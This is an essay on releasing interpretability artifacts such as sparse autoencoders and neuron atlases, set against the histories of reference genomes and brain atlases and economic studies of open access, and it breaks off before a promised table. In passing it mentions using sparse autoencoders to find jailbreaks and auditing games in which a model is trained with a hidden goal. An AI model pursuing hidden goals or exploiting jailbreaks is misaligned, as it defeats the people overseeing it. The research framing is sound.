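# What the histories of reference genomes and brain atlases suggest about releasing open interpretability artifacts

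## Reference genomes, brain atlases and open interpretability releases

A reference atlas is a description of a complicated object that a whole field uses as its common starting point. Geneticists describe a patient's DNA by listing where it differs from an agreed sequence, and neuroscientists report a finding by giving its position in a standard brain. Since about 2020, AI laboratories have been publishing comparable catalogues of the parts inside trained neural networks, along with files and software that let outsiders look those parts up. This work belongs to interpretability, the attempt to explain what a model computes between its input and its output. Engineers create a language model by setting up a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers, not by designing each part, so anyone who wants a list of the parts has to get it by measurement, much as anatomists did.

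An interpretability artifact can cost a great deal to produce, and the laboratory that pays for it must then decide whether to release it. A release raises the questions of how much it is worth to other people, how it biases their later research, and who should govern it by setting the terms, correcting mistakes and deciding when a new version replaces the old one. Genetics and neuroscience have faced similar questions for decades, and some of the evidence from those fields is well quantified. How much of it applies to interpretability depends on how similar models are to genomes and brains. One obvious difference is that a model's owner has a perfect copy of every number in it and can change any of them at will.

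### What makes something a reference

A reference is a description of one object, or a composite of several, that a field agrees to compare everything else with. This agreement distinguishes a reference from a dataset, which is a record of observations. A thousand genomes on a server are only a dataset until people start describing other genomes by their differences from a particular sequence. A tool, such as a sequencing machine, is a way of making observations.

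Biologists also keep type specimens, which are easy to confuse with references. A type specimen is the preserved animal or plant that fixes what a species name refers to. If two botanists disagree about which plant should have the name, they can settle it by consulting the pressed specimen in the herbarium, even if that specimen is stunted and atypical. A reference has to meet a higher standard because later measurements depend on its details.

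An atlas is a systematic map of an object that names its parts and gives their positions. It becomes a reference if enough people adopt it, but many atlases never do. For language models, an *interpretability artifact* is anything released to help others study a model's internals. This looser term is convenient but imprecise, because it covers datasets, tools and would-be references alike. A laboratory can release a large number of files without researchers in the field agreeing to use any of them as a reference.

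### Genomes and brains

A reference genome, which geneticists also call an assembly, is the agreed DNA sequence of a species, issued in numbered versions. It is mainly used to work out where pieces of sequenced DNA belong, because the most common sequencing machines read DNA as millions of short fragments in no particular order. Software places each fragment where it best fits the reference and records any letters that differ. If someone's DNA differs a lot from the reference at some spot, the software may misplace fragments from that spot or fail to place them. This is an example of reference bias, the systematic error that arises when a method reads data less accurately because they differ from the reference. A pangenome, which is a reference built from many genomes that stores their differences as well as a sequence, is partly an attempt to reduce this bias. References can also distort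 what people choose to study, through the streetlight effect. The term comes from a joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a lamp because the light is better there, and it means the narrowing of research towards options on which data already exist.

The Human Genome Project, an international public effort that ran from 1990 to 2003, produced the first human reference genome. The US government's Human Genome Project Information Archive lists its primary goals as finding the complete set of human genes, making them accessible for further study, and determining the human DNA sequence. In 1998 it gained a private rival, Celera Genomics, led by the biologist Craig Venter, which planned to finish sooner and sell access to its data. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000 and published them separately in February 2001. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI)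 led the American side of the public project with the Department of Energy. Its announcement, *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), declared the project complete on April 14, 2003, more than two years ahead of schedule, although stretches of repetitive DNA remained unread until the 2020s. By April 2003, researchers had also finished the genomes of the bacterium *E. coli*, yeast, a roundworm and the fruit fly, and had drafts for the mouse and rat.

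Brain atlases have no single founding project. In 1909 the German neurologist Korbinian Brodmann divided the cortex into numbered areas based on how cells were arranged in stained slices, and people still call the primary visual cortex "area 17". Such a division of the brain into named regions is called a parcellation. A parcellation doesn't provide coordinates, so the French neurosurgeon Jean Talairach devised a grid anchored on landmarks deep inside the brain. The 1988 atlas he published with Pierre Tournoux applied the grid to the postmortem brain of one 60-year-old woman. In the 1990s the Montreal Neurological Institute (MNI) averaged the scans of 305 people into a brain template, a standard image with its own coordinate system. Software warps each individual scan to fit the template. The Allen Institute, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in Seattle in 2003, finished a molecular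 atlas in 2006 showing where some 20,000 genes are active in the mouse brain. It put the atlas online for free and later built one for the human brain.

Positions are harder to define in brains than in genomes. DNA is a string, so a position in it is a count of letters. Brains differ in size and folding, so what counts as "the same place" in two brains is partly a choice. Language models partly resemble both in this respect.

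### The parts of a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and carries it up through a stack of layers. A standard layer contains two blocks. Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time. Both blocks add their output to the running list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as

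$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the list after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the list once attention has added its share. Any number, or list of numbers, that the model computes along the way is an activation. With an open-weight model, one whose learned parameters anyone can download, outsiders can run the model and read the activations off. With a closed model they depend on the owner.

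Neurons are the obvious parts of a model to catalogue. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as one unit in the intermediate layer of an MLP, whose output is a single activation. Each neuron is identified exactly by its layer and number, and nobody has to train anything to find it. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to seemingly unrelated things. A famous example from an early image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

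The leading explanation has been the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model encodes more concepts than its activations have dimensions. A space with thousands of dimensions has only thousands of exactly perpendicular directions but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular, and a model can use those to encode concepts without much interference as long as few are active at once. Each neuron then responds to many concepts. Barez and colleagues still call this a hypothesis, not an established fact. Polysemantic neurons can appear even in networks with more neurons than they need, and in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits built from neurons are as sparse as those built from the learned directions that most of the field uses instead.

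### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is right, the useful parts are directions in activation space. The standard tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. In an early demonstration, Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 such directions, including one each for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

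An SAE has two steps, an encoder and a decoder. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, they are

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $x$ is the activation, a list of $n$ numbers, and $\hat{x}$ is the attempt to rebuild it. In between sits $f(x)$, a list of $M$ numbers, with $M$ much larger than $n$ and nearly all of the entries zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction in the dictionary, or latent, and the matching entry of $f(x)$ tells how much of it to use. People often call a latent a feature when they take it to match a concept. The function $\sigma$ makes the zeros. Lieberum and colleagues use one called JumpReLU, which keeps an entry if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training then minimizes

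$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0,$$

the squared error of the reconstruction plus a charge of $\lambda$ for every latent in use.

A tiny case shows what the trade-off does. Let the activation be two numbers, $x = (3.4,\ 3.7)$, and let the dictionary hold three directions of length one:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = (0,\ 1), \qquad d_3 = (0.6,\ 0.8).$$

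Use the same three directions as the rows of the encoder, set the biases to zero, and give every latent a threshold of 4. Encoding multiplies $x$ by each direction in turn. The first gives 3.4 and the second gives 3.7. The third gives $0.6 \times 3.4 + 0.8 \times 3.7 = 2.04 + 2.96 = 5$. Only the last clears the threshold, so $f(x) = (0,\ 0,\ 5)$. Decoding gives

$$\hat{x} = 5 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) = (3,\ 4).$$

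The reconstruction is off by $0.4$ in one number and $-0.3$ in the other, so the squared error is $0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25$. This is about 1% of the squared length of $x$, which is 25.25.

The sum $3.4\,d_1 + 3.7\,d_2$ reconstructs $x$ exactly, but it needs two latents, so its loss is $2\lambda$. The inexact version uses one latent and has a loss of $0.25 + \lambda$, which is lower whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.25. At $\lambda = 1$ the losses are 1.25 for the inexact version and 2 for the exact one, and at $\lambda = 0.1$ they are 0.35 and 0.2. The parts that an SAE produces therefore depend to some degree on a setting that its maker picks. Real releases address this by offering each dictionary at several levels of sparsity.

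*Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionaries for Qwen3-1.7B, the company's small open-weight model. The model's activations contain 2,048 numbers, and the dictionaries are 16 times that size, with about 33,000 latents, of which at most 50 or 100 can be non-zero for any one token. In another of the team's dictionaries, latent 6159 relates to Chinese-language text. The number 6159 identifies that latent only within that SAE. If another SAE were trained on the same layer, there would be no reason for its latent 6159 to relate to Chinese. In this respect, latents are more like regions of the brain than positions on a chromosome.

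Training also yields unlabeled directions. To describe a latent, someone has to look at the passages on which it is active and guess what they have in common. Because there are millions of latents, another language model usually does this. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) test these guesses by giving a model the description and a shuffled list of passages, and asking it to pick those that activate the latent. They also measure how much worse the original model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. They add that the field has no consensus on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality.

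A transcoder is a close relative. An SAE imitates what a layer contains, while a transcoder imitates what it computes: given the input to an MLP, it has to predict the MLP's output, again through a few active latents. Its error term is

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}(f(x)) \rVert_2^2,$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the prediction. The gain comes in tracing cause and effect. If one holds the attention pattern fixed, the direct connection between two transcoder latents in different layers becomes linear, so a researcher can work out how much the earlier one contributed to the later one by multiplying and adding. A *skip* transcoder has an extra linear path from input to output, which leaves the latents free for whatever the MLP does that is not linear. *Cross-layer* transcoders do the same job for many layers together.

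### What laboratories have released

The first large catalogue of this kind was OpenAI's *Microscope*, which in 2020 put online a visualization of every neuron in every significant layer of eight or nine well-known vision models (the announcement gives both numbers). The models and the visualization software were already public, but making all the images can take hundreds of GPU hours. OpenAI argued that with the images online, looking up a neuron would take seconds instead of minutes. Each neuron also got its own link, which was probably useful because five versions of InceptionV1 were in circulation, and a claim about one of its neurons was hard to check without knowing which version had been used. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation of every neuron in the much older GPT-2. OpenAI released all the explanations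 and described them as imperfect.

Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in 2024 for its open-weight Gemma 2 models, was a much larger project. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or more than 2,000 counting every level of sparsity. The 400 have over 30 million latents in total, though many probably overlap. Training them took over 20% of the computing used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Lieberum and colleagues also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. Each Gemma 2 9B activation is 3,584 numbers at 4 bytes each, so 8 billion tokens take up roughly 100 tebibytes for a single site in a single layer. They stored the activations because, by their calculations, keeping them for 10 to 100 days typically costs less than a tenth of generating them one more time.

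Gemma Scope 2 followed on December 19, 2025. It covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both the base and chat versions. Every layer has transcoders and SAEs at three sites (the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream), though the largest dictionaries exist for only four layers of each model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the announcement, reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times the earlier figure, and over 1 trillion trained parameters, dozens of times as many as the largest model studied. Cross-layer transcoders exist only for the two smallest models, probably because their parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers. Both Gemma Scope releases have a CC-BY-4.0 licence, which lets anyone use them, including commercially, if they credit the source.

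Alibaba's Qwen-Scope, from May 2026, covers seven models of the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. It includes SAEs for every layer of each model, but only for the residual stream. The Qwen Team trained them on in-house data and presents them more as tools for developers than as an atlas. In one demonstration, a model answering an English prompt slips into Chinese. The team ranks the latents by activation, finds the Chinese-language one near the top and suppresses it, and the answer stays in English. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) followed a month later and describes a separate suite for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models. According to a footnote, the weights will be released "in the coming months".

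| Release | Models | Parts catalogued | Where in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope (2020) | Eight or nine vision models | Neurons | Every significant layer |
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, some of 27B | 16,000 to 1 million latents per SAE | Three sites in every layer of 2B and 9B |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 16,000 to 1 million latents per SAE, plus transcoders | Three sites in every layer |
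| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 32,000 to 128,000 latents per SAE | Residual stream in every layer |

Anthropic has mostly released tools rather than catalogues. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that works without a dictionary. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a paragraph of English, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the paragraph, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The paragraphs can be wrong, sometimes including details that were never in the text, and generating them takes a lot of compute, at hundreds of tokens for each activation. Anthropic used the method on its own closed Claude models and released the training code with trained autoencoders for several open ones. The method has no fixed list of parts, so it is a tool by the definitions above. Anthropic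 also worked with the non-profit Decode Research on a library for tracing circuits, the chains of parts behind a particular answer, in open-weight models. This library is a tool too. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, add the J++ lens, a single linear map for each layer that reads out the concepts a model is representing there.

Nearly all of these end up on Neuronpedia, a website that the former Apple engineer Johnny Lin created in 2023 and that Anthropic and several grant-makers help to fund. Visitors can search more than 50 million latents by meaning, see the passages that activate each one, and turn it up or down to watch the model's answers change. The releases come from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba, Fudan University and many individuals, among others. The site is the closest thing the field has to a common atlas, although its maps use separate coordinates and nobody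 has merged them.

The newest releases go back to neurons. *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed*, from an independent project called the Neuron Persona Library, covers all 442,368 MLP neurons of one Alibaba model. The project pushed each neuron up and then down and asked the model who it was. In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, the model claimed to be something other than an AI, in one case a smallpox virus. The project used a single prompt, and no human has checked the labels. On November 10, 2026, the company Goodfire published its own neuron atlas alongside the study by Tigges and colleagues. Anthropic is putting less effort into complete maps. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that the company's team had long focused mainly on decomposing models into interpretable components, but had turned over the past year to work likely to help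 with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google has moved on to Gemma 4, and in autumn 2026 the only SAE release for it on Neuronpedia's list came from one researcher, David Chanin.

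## Openness: how much research free release produces

Google DeepMind and Alibaba paid for their dictionaries and then released them for free. It is hard to tell from the research that follows how much of it a free release produced, because people tend to build resources for subjects that are already popular. The best evidence comes from genetics, where economists have found similar genes or mice that came with different terms of access for reasons that had little to do with their scientific promise.

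A resource is open if anyone can get it for free, use it for any purpose and pass it on. Disclosing a resource only requires letting people see it. Celera, the private rival of the Human Genome Project, disclosed its genome in 2001 without making it open.

### Celera's genes

After Celera published its draft in February 2001, anyone could view the sequence on its website or order a free DVD if they agreed not to redistribute the data or use it commercially. Academics could use it for research and publish the results. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, while universities and non-profit institutes paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. A company that wanted to turn the data into a product had to negotiate a licence.

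These terms mattered only for genes that the public project had not yet sequenced, since public laboratories posted their data within 24 hours under an agreement called the Bermuda Principles. It was common knowledge that the public project would sequence the remaining genes by 2003, but companies paid anyway because, according to Craig Venter, "they didn't want to wait for it."

Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, used this episode to measure how much the restrictions reduced later research and the development of diagnostic tests. Of the 27,882 genes in her data, 1,682 (about 6%) were under Celera's terms for a year or two. She compared them with 2,851 other genes that became public in 2001. For each gene, she counted later papers on its links to diseases and other traits and checked whether any laboratory offered a diagnostic test that used it.

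| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 | Gap | Gap after controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.88 | −0.26 |
| At least a tentative link to a trait | 40.1% | 56.3% | −16.2 points | −12.8 points |
| A firmly established link | 4.6% | 7.3% | −2.7 points | −1.4 points |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% | −2.4 points | −1.3 points |

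If Celera's terms caused the whole raw gap, they prevented about 1,400 papers and 40 diagnostic tests, but Celera's genes were probably less promising to begin with. Part of the public project targeted genes with known medical value, such as the Huntington's disease gene, which left more of the obscure ones to Celera. Scientists had also written fewer papers about Celera's genes before 2001. Adjusting for each gene's earlier papers and its position in the genome shrinks the gap in papers by about 70%, as the last column of the table shows. These controls may miss other differences.

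Williams therefore also compared each gene with itself over time. Her equation is

$$\text{outcome}_{gy} = \alpha + \delta_g + \gamma_y + \beta\,\text{celera}_{gy} + \varepsilon_{gy},$$

where $g$ is the gene and $y$ is the year. The term $\delta_g$ absorbs everything permanent about a gene, including how promising it was, and $\gamma_y$ absorbs whatever changed for all genes in a given year, such as research budgets. The variable $\text{celera}_{gy}$ is 1 while a gene is under Celera's terms and 0 once it is public. The remaining coefficient, $\beta$, is then the effect of the terms. It came out at 0.11 fewer papers per gene per year, or 45% of the average. The chance that a gene had at least a tentative link to a trait was 8.3 percentage points lower, or 22% of the average. Papers increased in the first year after a gene became public and stayed at the higher level. If researchers had just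 been sitting on finished papers until the restrictions ended, there should have been a burst followed by a drop.

The cleanest comparison is between Celera genes that became public in different years. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and the number of earlier papers on a gene doesn't predict the year it was re-sequenced. The 2002 genes gained papers that year, and the 2003 genes gained them a year later. After that, both groups attracted papers at similar rates, but the 2003 genes remained less well understood for as long as Williams followed them. Her data are consistent with each extra year of restriction causing the permanent loss of a year of research, though they are somewhat noisy and the difference between the groups is statistically significant in only some years. The NBER's *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation* (2011),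 a summary of an earlier draft, offers one possible reason for the lasting gap: research on a gene may get cheaper as knowledge about it accumulates, which would keep genes that start late at a disadvantage.

Williams sums up the loss as 20 to 30 percent, a fair middle figure for a wide range of estimates. With controls, the loss is about 12 to 15 percent for papers and 22 to 23 percent for diagnostic tests. Comparing each gene with itself over time gives a much larger loss for papers, 45 percent.

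None of this shows that the world would have been better off without Celera. The public project originally planned to finish in 2005. Celera formed in May 1998 with a plan to finish within three years, and the public project then moved its own deadline to 2003 and added an early draft. Many observers thought that Celera was the reason. A rough calculation suggests that this could matter more than the restrictions. Celera's terms covered 1,047 genes for about one year and 635 for about two, which makes roughly 2,300 gene-years. Even if each of these cost a full year of research, bringing all 27,882 genes forward by a single month would have made up for it. (This treats all genes as equally valuable and equally affected. If the race sped up only half of them, it would take two months.)

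Williams claims only that, given Celera's entry, some other way of paying the company might have been better. For instance, a public body could have bought out Celera's rights and released the data immediately. She also points out that researchers who avoided Celera's genes may have worked on other genes instead. In that case, her estimates partly measure research that moved, and the total loss was smaller.

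### Engineered mice and maps of tumours

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two techniques, Cre-lox and Onco, for engineering laboratory mice. Academics who wanted to use the mice needed costly licences and had to report to DuPont every year on their progress. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) negotiated agreements that removed most of this burden. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), researchers then only had to fill out a one-page form and pay a small fee. DuPont also gave up its claims on whatever academics later discovered with the mice.

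*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) examined 2,171 papers that each introduced a new strain of mouse. Researchers who use a strain usually cite the paper that introduced it, so citations are a reasonable measure of use. The agreements covered 130 of the strains. Most of the others were "knock-out" mice, made with a technique whose patent the University of Utah did not enforce. After a two-year allowance for publication delays, citations to the strains under the agreements rose by 30% relative to the others. The increase was 22% in the first three years and 43% later. Most of the additional citations came from researchers or institutions that had not cited the strain before.

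Cre-lox mice had been harder to get than Onco mice, and their citations rose more, by 47% compared with 27%. We would expect this if easier access caused the increases, although only 28 of the strains were Cre-lox.

In the published version of the mouse study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) found that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. This eases a common worry about openness, that nobody will make the next resource if they have to give it away. However, the agreements were for public-sector researchers, so DuPont could presumably still charge companies.

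The largest effect comes from cancer genome projects, which look for mutations across all the genes in hundreds of tumours and publish the results. In *Charted Territory*, Kao (2023) studied 168 of these projects from 2004 to 2016. When one of them reported a mutation in a particular gene in a particular cancer, private investment in clinical trials for that combination rose by 66%, and investment from all sources rose by 46%. Kao mainly counted phase II trials, which are the first major test of whether a drug is safe and works. The effect was bigger for mutations that drive a cancer's growth than for incidental ones. It was especially strong for companies that had published little gene-sequencing research of their own, which suggests that the published results gave them information they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

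However, Kao compares cancers that have a public map with cancers that don't have one yet, so her 66% combines the benefit of making a map with the benefit of making it public. Her comparison is more relevant to a laboratory deciding whether to train a set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at all than to one that already has them and is deciding whether to publish, for which the studies of Celera and the mice are more relevant.

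### Why gene patents seem to have done little harm

*How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2015) found that gene patents had almost no effect on research, in contrast to the reduction found in Williams's study. It compared 15,524 genes that appeared in at least one US patent application filed after November 2000. The patent office granted a patent for 4,858 of the genes and never did for the other 10,666. The two groups attracted similar amounts of research both before and after the applications. The results tend to rule out changes of more than 5 to 15 percent in either direction, depending on the outcome, with limits as tight as 2 percent for papers and clinical trials.

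Sampat and Williams checked this using differences in how lenient patent examiners are. Applications go to examiners almost at random, so a gene whose application gets a lenient examiner is more likely to be patented for reasons unrelated to its value. This method also suggests that the effect was small, but its estimates are much less precise, and for diagnostic tests they can't rule out a decline of up to 42 percent.

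Companies apply for patents on genes that already look valuable, so a simple comparison of patented genes with all other genes would have suggested that patents help. Laboratories use 13.6% of patented genes in diagnostic tests, but only 6.2% of the rest.

Sampat and Williams think disclosure explains why Celera's contract reduced research when gene patents didn't. Applicants for a gene patent had to submit the exact DNA sequence, which then went into GenBank, the main open database, whether or not the patent office approved the application. Researchers could find, copy and analyze the sequence, and the patent only gave its owner a claim on some of the uses. Celera's ban on redistribution kept its data out of GenBank. It also made people nervous. One scientist told Williams she wasn't sure whether she was allowed to share the data with her own graduate students.

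Alternatively, gene patents may have been too narrow or too rarely enforced to matter. Lawyers disagreed about how much ordinary research infringed them, and very few of the patents went to court. If this is right, we can't infer much from the results about what broad, well-enforced patents would do. The mice fit both explanations, because DuPont both enforced its patents and made the animals hard to get, and research increased when it stopped doing both.

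None of these studies changed only the right to redistribute, so they can't establish that redistribution is what counts. But practical obstacles to obtaining and sharing a resource do seem to matter more than who formally owns it. Restricting ownership to promote openness could also backfire. Celera designed its contract only after it had mostly failed to get patents, and an AI laboratory that can't get one form of protection can likewise choose a more restrictive one or release nothing.

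The effect of openness should also depend on how hard the resource was to get before. Staudt (2020) studied biomedical articles that became free to read on PubMed Central, an online archive. Scientists and inventors used the typical article only modestly more, while the general public used it substantially more. Scientists often already have access through their universities, which may be why their use rose less.

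### Do the same arguments apply to interpretability artifacts?

The argument for releasing artifacts such as SAEs has four premises:

1. They are expensive to make.
2. They are cheap to copy.
3. Other people will use them.
4. This use will improve our understanding of models or make them safer.

The first premise is true of complete sets, as the amount of computation needed for the original Gemma Scope shows. Its successor was even harder to produce, and McDougall and colleagues had to split its multi-layer dictionaries across many devices to train them.

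But most projects don't need a complete set of SAEs. A researcher studying one layer of a small model can train a single SAE with the free library SAELens. Methods that need less compute may also be good enough. McDougall and colleagues mention *probing*, which trains a simple classifier to detect a concept in a model's activations, and *steering vectors*, which change a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. Without Gemma Scope, some of its users would presumably have done similar research with one of these alternatives. Only the remaining projects, such as those that trace a computation through every layer, depend on the release.

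The second premise is easy to check with arithmetic. One of Alibaba's dictionaries for Qwen3-1.7B has about 33,000 latents, each with 2,048 numbers in the encoder and another 2,048 in the decoder. That makes about 134 million numbers, or roughly half a gigabyte at 4 bytes each. By the same arithmetic, all of Gemma Scope 2 would take up around 4 terabytes, which would fit on one large hard drive and is a tiny fraction of the data Google stored to produce it.

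Besides the files, people want labels and a way to browse the latents, which take more work to provide. Forty days after the release of Gemma Scope 2, Neuronpedia was still uploading pages and labels for some of the models, according to its newsletter *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026). By then, visitors could browse more than 64 million latents from ten versions of Gemma 3. Neuronpedia can host them because Google's licence allows anyone to redistribute the files. Under terms like Celera's, each visitor would have had to get the files from Google.

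The makers of these artifacts have published mostly qualitative evidence that people use them. McDougall and colleagues refer to a surge of recent work with SAEs and say that the quality of the research that followed the first Gemma Scope encouraged them to make another, but they don't give the number of papers or downloads. Neuronpedia's figure of 64 million latents measures supply, and people may never look at most of them.

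Outsiders have built on the releases. Michael Hanna and two colleagues extended Anthropic's circuit-tracing library to work with many more models, and Neuronpedia then used it to offer circuit tracing for Gemma 3. This tool isn't itself a discovery about Gemma, but it makes later discoveries easier. McDougall and colleagues list research projects they would like to see, including explaining why jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) work, finding the causes of hallucinations, and checking whether the reasoning a model writes down is the reasoning it actually uses. The list helps in judging what Google hoped to get from the release, but it isn't evidence that anyone has taken up the projects.

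Uptake counts don't measure how much research a release caused. Suppose that 200 papers used Gemma Scope. Without it, some of the researchers would have trained their own SAEs, used another method, or studied a different model. The number of papers that exist because of Gemma Scope could be anywhere from nearly zero to more than 200, since those papers may have inspired others. Comparing Gemma with models that have no public SAEs wouldn't solve this, because companies are more likely to make SAEs for models that researchers already like. Comparisons of patented and unpatented genes have the same problem. Download counts are also easy to inflate, because one automated script can produce thousands of downloads.

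The fourth premise is the hardest to establish. In genetics, economists could study diagnostic tests as well as papers, and Kao found that trials were more likely to have promising results when a map was available. Interpretability has fewer such outcomes to study. Google DeepMind's own researchers have had disappointing results with SAEs on some practical tasks, and McDougall and colleagues still list finding tasks that allow SAEs to be compared with simple alternatives as an open problem. They also suggest using SAEs to find new jailbreaks, which helps developers who want to fix them but can also help attackers, so more use does not automatically improve safety.

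A better measure might be an *auditing game*, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden goal and another team tries to discover it. If auditors succeed more often with an SAE than without one, the SAE is useful for at least one task that matters for safety.

### How to measure the effect of a release

A laboratory could estimate the causal effect of free release on research by varying only the timing of release, as in the Celera episode, where all the genes eventually became public. It could train the same kind of SAEs for 40 small open-weight models and pair models of similar size, age and popularity with researchers. It would then flip a coin for each pair to decide which model's SAEs to release immediately and which to release a year later.

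The outcome should be the number of papers about each model's internals, *whatever method they use*. Counting only papers that use the new SAEs would be pointless, since the models that are still waiting would have none by construction. If $R$ is the average number of papers for models whose SAEs are public and $H$ is the average for those whose SAEs the laboratory is holding back, the estimated effect is

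$$\Delta = (R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{before}}) - (H_{\text{after}} - H_{\text{before}}).$$

Here is an example with invented numbers. Both groups start with an average of 10 papers per model. A year later, the models with public SAEs have 18 and the others have 14, so

$$\Delta = (18 - 10) - (14 - 10) = 4.$$

If 12 of the 18 papers used the SAEs, an uptake count would have overstated the effect by a factor of three.

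Even 4 may be too high. Suppose the release produced no new research, and both groups would have reached 16 papers without it. If researchers then moved two papers per pair from the model without public SAEs to the one with them, the totals would again be 18 and 14, and the estimate would still be 4. Williams had the same worry about researchers switching between genes. The problem is probably worse for language models, because many projects could use one small model as well as another.

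To get around this, the laboratory could randomize people instead of models. It could invite applications for early access, give the SAEs to a random half of the applicants, and compare everything the two halves produce over the next year. Someone who drops one project to start another would then count only once. The laboratory could also have both halves play the same auditing game to test the SAEs' usefulness directly. There would be enough applicants only if the artifact were popular, but randomizing models has a sample-size problem too. Williams had 1,682 restricted genes to work with, and researchers care about far fewer open-weight models.

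The drawback is that the experiment would have to ban people with early access from sharing the files until the year is over, much like Celera's ban on redistribution. The ban would also keep the files off sites like Neuronpedia for that year, so the experiment would miss any benefit from many people using and improving the same public copy.

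## Coverage: how a partial map directs research

Releasing a map freely seems to increase the amount of research on the object it describes. The map's coverage, meaning which parts it shows and in what detail, also influences which parts people study. Coverage can be complete but uneven. For example, Gemma Scope 2 includes every layer of each model but describes four of them much more fully than the others.

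When researchers neglect a subject because they don't know how promising it is, better information would solve the problem, but it may not be enough to prevent the streetlight effect. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) show in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* that the effect can arise even when the data are accurate and every researcher knows the odds and reasons correctly about them.

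### How accurate data can narrow a search

In the model, researchers choose between projects with a low, medium or high payoff. Everyone knows how common each payoff is, but nobody knows which project has which. There are two periods and at least as many researchers as projects. In each period the researchers choose one after another, and each can see the earlier choices. After the first period, everyone learns the payoff of every project that somebody tried. In the second period, each researcher can pick one of these or an untried project. If several researchers pick the same project, each gets the full payoff.

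Suppose there are five researchers and five projects, and that a project pays 0 with probability 0.6, 4 with probability 0.3 and 10 with probability 0.1. An untried project is then worth $0.3 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 10 = 2.2$ on average. Without any data, the researchers spread out and try all five, so each expects 2.2 in the first period. In the second period they all move to the best project. The chance that at least one project pays 10 is

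$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.410.$$

The chance that all five yield 0 is $0.6^5 \approx 0.078$, which leaves a chance of about 0.513 that the best one yields 4. The expected value of the second period is therefore $0.513 \times 4 + 0.410 \times 10 \approx 6.15$, and each researcher expects about 8.35 in total.

Now suppose everyone learns at the start that one project yields 4. A researcher who tries something else gives up $4 - 2.2 = 1.8$ on average in the first period. The only benefit is a 10% chance of finding a project that yields 10, which would add 6 in the second period, so the expected gain is 0.6. Exploring isn't worthwhile for any individual, so all five take the known project twice, get 8 each, and never find one that yields 10.

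Because all five researchers would benefit from a discovery, the first to explore would raise each one's expected second-period payoff by 0.6, a total gain of 3 against a loss of only 1.8. But the explorer alone bears that loss and gets a fifth of the gain, so each researcher would rather someone else explored.

In general, nobody explores if

$$M - (p_L L + p_M M + p_H H) > p_H (H - M),$$

where $L$, $M$ and $H$ are the three payoffs and the $p$'s are their probabilities. With the other numbers as above, this is true if the medium payoff is more than 2.5. Payoffs also fall below the no-data average if the medium payoff is less than about 4.29. The trap therefore needs a known option that is good enough to tempt individuals but not good enough to make up for the lost exploration.

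Comparing 8 with 8.35 slightly understates the harm, because the 8.35 includes unlucky groups whose projects all have zero value. The following table compares groups that face the same projects and differ only in whether they know one project's value.

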